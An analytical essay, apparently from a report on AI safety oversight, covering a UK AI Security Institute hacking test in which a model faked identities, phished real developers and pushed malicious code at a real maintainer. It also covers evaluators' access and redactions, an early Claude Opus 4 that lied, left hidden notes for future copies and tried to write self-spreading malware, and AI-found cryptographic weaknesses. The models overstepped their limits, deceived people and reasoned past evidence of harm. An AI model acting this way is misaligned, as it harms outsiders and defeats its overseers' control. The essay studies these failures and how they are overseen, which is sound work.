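The institute also did not name the five models that stayed within the test, and this is harder to justify. Their names would have helped people choose between models. If some were unreleased, the institute could have withheld only those names.

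For *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main hacking law, and whether any of those affected were considering legal action. The Cabinet Office, which had taken over responsibility for the institute in July, did not immediately respond. The basic offence under the Act requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, so staff who had no idea what the model was doing probably didn't commit it. The government could have said whether it had asked the police to consider this.

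According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute declined the magazine's interview requests and the government made no staff available. Not everyone was clear which department was responsible. Two days after the report, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) still described the institute as part of the science department.

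### How the report divided responsibility

The institute had reasons to slant its report in either direction. Emphasising the models' behaviour would make its own mistakes look smaller, while emphasising those mistakes would please Anthropic and OpenAI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill for access.

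The blog post blames both sides. It starts with the models, explaining that they pursued the task persistently and tried routes that nobody had intended. It then gives several factors that were the institute's responsibility:

- In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope.
- The models had open internet access, and the institute had no monitoring designed to catch misbehaviour during the test.
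- Nobody had specifically told the models to avoid misusing the internet or deceiving people.

The institute also admitted that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". That admission is much more candid than OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, which left out weeks of warning signs.

The institute argues that the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because some models misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. That is a good argument, but its strength depends on how many of the ten runs had a faulty prompt, and the post gives no figure. The institute's mistake would look like the main trigger if nine runs were affected, but would hardly matter if only two were.

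It also doesn't explain why the test went ahead when it did. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and the institute had further warnings from its own research. It published a blog post on 21 July about models cheating in its hacking tests, and another on 23 July about weaknesses in how AI companies monitor their models. The unsanctioned activity in the institute's poorly monitored test began on 25 July.

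In places the post makes the test sound safer than it was. It says the incident "occurred in a controlled evaluation", but in the most serious case a stranger's good judgement stopped the model. It also describes the behaviour as the kind the institute "exists to uncover". That is the institute's job, but it should do it without involving the public.

Outside experts assigned blame differently. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, told Scientific American that the recent incidents had different causes but shared a failure to monitor: "You just don't test without monitoring." Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, warned that talk of AI "going rogue" could obscure the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and supported disclosing the incident, but agreed that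 monitoring should have been in place from the start. He was also more worried about the models, because similar behaviour had appeared at several companies that had strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

OpenAI said the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use. Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test such models safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasted its own incidents, in which models got online because of a misconfiguration, with the institute's incident, in which the model "had been deliberately given internet access". These statements are accurate, but they suit the companies. The institute could just as fairly reply that internet access didn't force Mythos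 5 to deceive anyone.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, has a page titled *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)*. The page lists the institute as the deployer, the organisation that put the models to use.

### Anthropic's assessment and the institute's follow-up

In August the institute couldn't say whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. According to The Record, its evidence included summaries of the model's reasoning written by a smaller Anthropic model, which at one point appeared to refuse to continue. The institute had access to the full reasoning for its follow-up. A tester that depends on a developer for this kind of evidence can report what a model did fairly quickly, but may need the developer's help to find out why.

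For the institute's October paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They restarted Mythos 5 at the point just before it submitted the malicious code. They also edited the summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

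Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When the researchers asked it directly under similar conditions, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. They concluded that this was probably "motivated reasoning", in which the model found excuses to continue because the attack would help it complete the task. For instance, it often treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such tools.

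The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 attempts, which they understandably found concerning. But the fall from 25 attacks to three suggests that the institute's omission in July mattered, and that a clear ban on targeting outsiders might have prevented most of the misbehaviour. The experiment can't prove this, because the researchers put the ban in the summary instead of the original instructions and started the model partway through an attack.

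Anthropic analysed the nine Mythos 5 runs that contained unsanctioned actions, especially the most serious one. It agreed with the institute that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. It also repeated that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, but added that this had been standard practice and no longer was.

XenoSpectrum reported a disagreement about whether Anthropic's newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised tests. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, the institute found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that its alignment was being tested, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore would not confidently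 attribute the better behaviour to training.

The institute's caution seems justified despite Anthropic's confidence, because the institute's results can't separate the two explanations. Anthropic knows far more about how it trained the models, but it also benefits if customers believe that training fixed the problem.

Each organisation described the other's analysis as independent, which is only partly true. Järviniemi and colleagues write that the two teams worked closely together and discussed their findings. A few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. This cooperation probably improved both analyses, but it makes their agreement less impressive than if they had worked separately. That they still disagree on some points is better evidence that neither simply deferred to the other.

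The institute's paper also focuses on the models' failures, especially those of Mythos 5. It mentions the institute's own security changes but doesn't examine the decisions that led to the incident.

### The pause, the new controls and the search of old tests

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work that week. The pause didn't cover all testing, since the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation before the model's September release.

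With support from the NCSC, the institute had made the three changes it promised in August:

- It put tighter controls on internet access, which it had said staff would in future need to justify each time.
- It introduced monitoring of tests as they run.
- It reassessed how it designs tests and the environments they run in.

These changes address the main failures the institute had admitted. It described the changes as one phase of a longer effort and said it hoped its account would help others doing similar work. The account is useful to other testers, but the public mostly has to take the institute's word that the new controls are adequate. The NCSC would have been an obvious choice to check them, but it had helped with the work.

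The institute also searched for similar behaviour in about 40,000 transcripts of past tests. iTnews reported that these contained nearly four million messages, or roughly 100 per transcript. The 122 runs in the July test produced more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 each. Most of the older tests were therefore probably much shorter, which would have given the models less time to run out of legitimate options and try something else. Finding few problems in them would give only limited reassurance about long tests.

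Readers also cannot easily judge how thorough the institute's search was. Anthropic's first search of its own tests had missed a break-in. By mid-November the institute's list of blog posts included no separate report on what its search had found. A short report giving the number of transcripts with internet access, the method and the results would show whether the July incident was an isolated case.

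### Who should investigate a government evaluator

In August the institute said it intended to work with METR on an independent review but had not settled the scope. In October it said it was sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" with METR. The institute's list of posts included no review in mid-November, though METR might publish one on its own website.

METR is a sensible choice for examining the models' behaviour because it had already investigated the Hugging Face incident and had publicly disagreed with OpenAI. But transcripts can't show who approved the internet access, whether anyone objected after OpenAI's disclosure, or why there was no live monitoring. METR would need internal messages, risk assessments and interviews to answer those questions. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with it, and the institute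 should give its own staff at least the same permission.

METR also has relationships with the companies involved. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's October review of part of an Anthropic risk report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did not redact anything, but METR still has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might prefer the institute to take most of the blame. The institute also defended its settings as common practice among evaluators, and METR, as an evaluator itself, may find common practice easier to excuse than an outsider would.

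The NCSC has the security expertise and can handle secret material. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, was fairly blunt after the incident. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes him as saying that relying on detection after the fact, which is how the institute caught its own problem, "will not be enough". But the NCSC is another part of government and helped to design the improvements, so it would partly be reviewing its own work.

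Developers can provide a different kind of check by refusing to hand over a model until the institute shows that it can contain the model. Their ability to refuse is usually a weakness of voluntary testing, but here it might do some good. A company that supplies a model with its safeguards off should ask how the tester will keep it away from the public. However, a developer whose model attacked someone is a poor judge of how much blame the tester deserves.

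The government's own decisions need a reviewer outside the government. A parliamentary committee could ask ministers and officials about the test, including the question about the police that the Cabinet Office didn't answer in August. The committee would probably lack the skills to interpret thousands of messages between a model and a computer network, so it could use METR's findings on what the models did and judge the officials itself. The institute would have to give the committee its internal records and let METR publish without government approval, apart from narrow redactions for security and privacy.

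Such a review would also help the institute in its other work. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI said it wanted to help establish best practice for developers but not to impose requirements. Its own mistake gives it useful experience for this, but developers will find it easier to resist calls for outside scrutiny if the institute hasn't accepted any itself.

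No US reporting law would require CAISI to disclose a similar incident either. The UK institute at least chose to publish. If one of CAISI's tests had gone similarly wrong after June, the public might have heard about it only from the victims.

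## Independent evaluators and the developer's right to redact

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can usually examine a frontier model before its release only if the developer gives them access. The access agreement also tends to set what they may publish. Until recently, many of their adverse findings reached the public through the developer's own documents or not at all.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

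In the system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and advised against releasing that version, either to the public or for use inside the company.

Apollo tested whether the model would deceive people to reach a goal. The early version did so readily and often stuck to its lies when questioned. In a few cases it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading malware. The scenarios were artificial, and Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

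Anthropic said its own tests of the early version had similar results. It attributed most of the behaviour to the model being too willing to follow harmful instructions, and said it had largely fixed this before release. The card included no second assessment by Apollo, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own account that the released version was better.

Anthropic chose to publish the advice, though no law required it to. It deserves credit for this, but the finding was also fairly easy to disclose because the company could present the problem and the fix together. A developer that had ignored the advice would have had much more reason to leave it out.

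OpenAI had similar discretion to decide which outside findings were relevant. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

### How evaluators began to publish for themselves

METR first tested GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

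In 2025 METR published its own report on OpenAI's GPT-5, with some cuts. METR's Lucas Sato listed them on the LessWrong forum: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. A list like this puts almost no burden on the developer and lets readers judge whether a cut looks suspicious.

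METR also began reviewing the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic redacts its own reports before publishing them, but METR can read the removed passages and tell the public whether Anthropic had good reason to remove them. In its first review, in October 2025, METR found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked.

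In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it made four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It judged that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm and add little to the public's understanding of the risk.

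METR was more critical of the evidence that Anthropic did publish. That May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

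Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original. Publishing both is good practice, because otherwise a developer could fix a mistake in its report before publication and leave no public record of the criticism.

### The terms announced in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies had already hosted short visits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that in March one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR had also worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging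 Face break-in.

Evaluators wanted this access because many problems arise long before a model is ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the behaviour emerged much earlier in development.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Anthropic supplies the team's six members with equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights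 to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covered agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
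|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to agreed areas | A few models and selected tests and records |
| What the developer can have cut | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can tell readers about cuts | That Anthropic made them, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

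All three evaluators can therefore warn readers about important redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. It protects readers because a developer gains less from hiding evidence if the evaluator can disclose that something important is missing. But readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement of evidence that readers can't see.

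The developers do not pay METR or Transluce for this work. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides workspace. Refusing payment removes one obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on developers to invite them back.

The developer, OpenAI, decides what to redact. If Transluce objects to a redaction, it can complain to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings. This is better than leaving the decision to the team whose work Transluce is criticising, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access.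 Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so an adverse finding could be kept from the public even without redactions. If Transluce found that one of these models routinely deceived its overseers, the board committee would learn of it, but the public report could cover only released models. Transluce disclosed this restriction in advance, so readers at least know not to treat a clean report as evidence about OpenAI's internal models.

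The other restriction covers what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But an employee's account may be the only evidence that, say, a manager ignored a warning, and OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't ask Apollo to cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

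Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* applies coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developer before the public, to serious weaknesses that attackers could exploit and that have a specific technical fix. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour, such as unreliability, in a different category.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about the access, writing that its own is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, since the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings.

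### Withheld examples in the October review

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report came out five days after the announcement about the six staff, but it was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Its authors, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions.

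METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. That reason is less comforting because it weakens with each more capable model. METR also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

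METR based part of its judgement on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic made no cuts to METR's review, so METR could tell readers this.

The public learned from the review that the missing examples made Anthropic look worse, which is more useful than knowing only that something is missing. Outsiders still can't tell how serious the failures were or whether a different monitoring system would have caught them. Other developers would probably like to know too, since they may have the same weaknesses.

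In its October announcement, Anthropic gave two general reasons for keeping safety information private: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The first is a good reason to withhold an example that explains how to evade monitoring, but it would be a weaker reason not to disclose how many such examples there were or whether Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

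### Redacted evidence in the November assessment

METR's next major report examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards, and Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for such a speedup.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's March visit. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

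METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The published evidence for this comes largely from an index of test scores. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The index alone therefore can't show whether the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled or barely changed.

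Other evidence presumably helped METR choose between these possibilities, but readers can't see most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

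Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason. If AI-assisted research is dangerous because it speeds up progress, teaching rivals how to do it would make the danger worse. But the same cuts protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

The redaction right was also broader than the "narrow" one Anthropic announced in October, because it covered any non-public information. METR had started work in August, so the older terms may have applied. If the new terms also cover any non-public information, they are not narrow.

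METR wrote that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. That uncertainty makes the redactions more harmful, since other researchers might have interpreted the evidence differently.

The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but the version METR read in private hedged more. Its best estimate was slightly under two, which Anthropic suspected was too high, though Anthropic also called it "plausible" that the overall figure was above two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

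Anthropic's public statement was accurate if the factor was 1.97, but it gave readers little idea of how close the factor was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted the private figures from METR's review but evidently did not.

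Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic didn't say so.

### Can evaluators replace a government body that does not publish?

CAISI publishes no reports on American models, so METR's reviews are some of the most detailed outside assessments of American developers. In some respects they go further than government institutes' tests, because CAISI and UK AISI mainly test the models they receive, while METR can interview a developer's staff and compare the developer's public claims with its private ones.

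METR has also published findings unfavorable to developers. Besides its reviews of Anthropic, it reported in October that OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents had several gaps. When testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work if they applied to it.

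METR's ties are a fair concern, but its published criticism is decent evidence that they haven't made it timid. Its lack of authority is a bigger problem. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors can legally inspect records and order changes, whereas METR can only publish its concerns or leave. Supervisors' findings about a bank are also normally confidential, which makes the comparison awkward for anyone who wants more disclosure.

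Evaluators also can't report on developers that don't invite them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but xAI didn't. Elon Musk has since expressed general support for embedded evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues, but that doesn't commit xAI to an agreement. CAISI and UK AISI need developers' consent too, though their governments can change the law to require access.

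Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and a compliance audit may reveal little about how dangerous a model is.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control over them. Under their proposal, developers could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators would tell readers when a redaction affects the conclusions. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if that failed.

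That last step would help with the November assessment in particular. Anthropic made the cuts because other developers might use the information, which is no reason to keep it from government officials who can protect it. Officials with the full evidence could check METR's judgement and act on it. But if they worked under CAISI's current restrictions, they couldn't publish their findings, and the public would still depend on METR even for the conclusion.

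## OpenAI and Anthropic tell the US government first about cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. The weaknesses are in widely used mathematics, and other people could find them without the models. Developers can often contain an adverse finding by restricting the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but that isn't enough in this case.

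No reporting law seems to have required the companies to tell anyone. California's incident rules apply mainly when someone has been harmed, and there is no sign that anyone has used these weaknesses in an attack.

### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same short statement. They wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed" and are not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

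The companies' plans are more informative than their reassurance. Both had expected to take several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. They know the details of the discovery, and rushing such a change is expensive, so they evidently take the problem seriously. Britain's cyber defence agency, the NCSC, had learned of the discovery from the Americans but kept its target of the end of 2030 for organisations' highest-priority systems. A business that sees both dates can't easily tell how much to hurry.

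### A week of partial warnings

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the "chaotic rollout" that the statement was meant to end. Later press reports cover what happened before and after that week.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October | Anthropic finds a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, according to the New York Times |
| November | OpenAI reproduces much of the result, according to the same report |
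| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography |
| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster move to post-quantum cryptography; eight technology companies back it |
| 3 December | The NCSC confirms the discovery; the New York Times reports that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic publish their joint statement |
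| 7 December | The New York Times reports that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography |
| 8 December | The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA addressed its 2 December advice to the operators of the most sensitive US government networks, which already faced a 1 January deadline under the agency's rules. The agency wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that, alongside quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". On the same day, it joined two other federal bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

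The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the next day that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms "currently in use". He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

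The New York Times report of 7 December relied on unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) summarised it and added that the finding does not show that Bitcoin, banks or communications systems have been breached. TMTPost's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞* reported that the two companies responded only by pointing to their joint statement.

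It is unclear how independent the two discoveries were. The companies wrote that they found the weaknesses "separately", but the Times described OpenAI as reproducing Anthropic's result. If OpenAI didn't know there was anything to find, two discoveries within about two months suggest that a third developer could soon make one too. That conclusion is weaker if OpenAI had heard a rumour, although other developers now know more than a rumour would have told OpenAI.

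### How experts worked out which algorithm was weak

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and lets people sign digital documents. The older RSA method relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, while elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a hard problem about points on a curve. Larger curves are harder to break. The best published attacks on a well-chosen 256-bit curve take about 2^128 steps, far too many for any computer, and a 384-bit curve raises that to about 2^192.

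The NSA did not name the broken algorithm, but it told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. These therefore include P-256, a very common 256-bit curve. On the day of the advisory, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", but that RSA and P-384 might do as a stopgap (Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). He also inferred that the attack needs only ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum computing. To reconcile the two American notices, he suggested that the attack may already work but cost too much for most attackers.

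The Times' report supported his main inferences. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), the flaw affects one version of elliptic curve cryptography, and exploiting it does not require a quantum computer.

Withholding the algorithm's name therefore achieved little. An independent cryptographer identified the algorithm within hours, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably do the same. The NSA could hardly have avoided giving it away, because it can't tell people which curves to stop using without hinting at which ones are weak. Keeping the method secret was probably much more useful, because carrying out an attack takes much more than knowing that it exists.

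People who couldn't read the advisory closely had a harder time interpreting it. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed but couldn't share all the details. He warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher at Columbia University, took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring (SMBlog, 2026, *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*). OpenAI and Anthropic had not broken RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

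Anthropic's paper of 30 November added to the confusion because it concerned the cryptography the NSA was telling everyone to switch to. Bellovin wrote that using the attack would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. But a reader who connected the paper with the NSA's warning might have decided to wait before switching, which was the wrong response. The companies did not publicly distinguish the paper from the warning until 5 December.

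Investors also had to guess whether bitcoin was at risk, since it depends on elliptic curves to prove that an owner has approved a payment. By 3 December, bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low and cybersecurity stocks had risen sharply, according to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026). That day the owners of four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the network's first year, moved their coins to more secure addresses. After the joint statement, which didn't specify whether bitcoin's owners were at risk, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

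### How coordinated disclosure works for software

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally reports it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the program, and sets or negotiates a date for publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, made 90 days a common deadline. The vendor writes a fix and sends it to users, and then the researcher publishes. If attackers are already using the flaw, the researcher may publish sooner.

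The private notice gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, and the deadline stops the vendor from keeping an embarrassing report secret indefinitely. Once the report is published, users can see why they need the fix, and other researchers can check that it works.

OpenAI and Anthropic followed the first part of this custom by giving private notice and limiting access to the details. If Anthropic made its discovery in October, the first public warning, the NSA's advisory, came between 32 and 62 days later, well under the usual 90.

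The rest of the process works badly for an algorithm, because an algorithm has no single vendor. Browsers, servers, phones and digital currencies may all depend on the same curve, and thousands of organisations decide when to replace it. Nobody can warn them all privately, so at some point someone has to tell the public. Large companies can do part of the work. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and people with automatic updates will get it without doing anything. Briefing companies such as Cloudflare early is therefore sensible, though it helps much less for a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates.

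The fix also existed before anyone found the flaw, since NIST released its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Installing it everywhere could take years, and there may never be a day when every system is ready and publication is completely safe.

Unlike a software fix, which protects a program from the day a user installs it, new encryption can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. Waiting to warn people therefore gives adversaries time to record more messages that they could later decrypt, even if nobody can carry out the attack yet.

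The most important omission is a deadline. The companies gave no date for publishing their methods, or even for deciding whether to publish them, so they could keep the methods secret after the reasons for secrecy no longer apply. A 90-day limit would probably be too short for a change this large, but they could have promised a public review every six months.

### Why Anthropic could publish the HAWK attack

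Anthropic had been far more open about an earlier cryptographic finding. On 28 July 2026 it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, and nobody had deployed it. Claude Mythos Preview did the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Anthropic also published a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. This attack does not threaten the full version.

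The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Strength is measured as an exponent, so if a scheme should take 2^128 steps to break, halving its strength reduces that to 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

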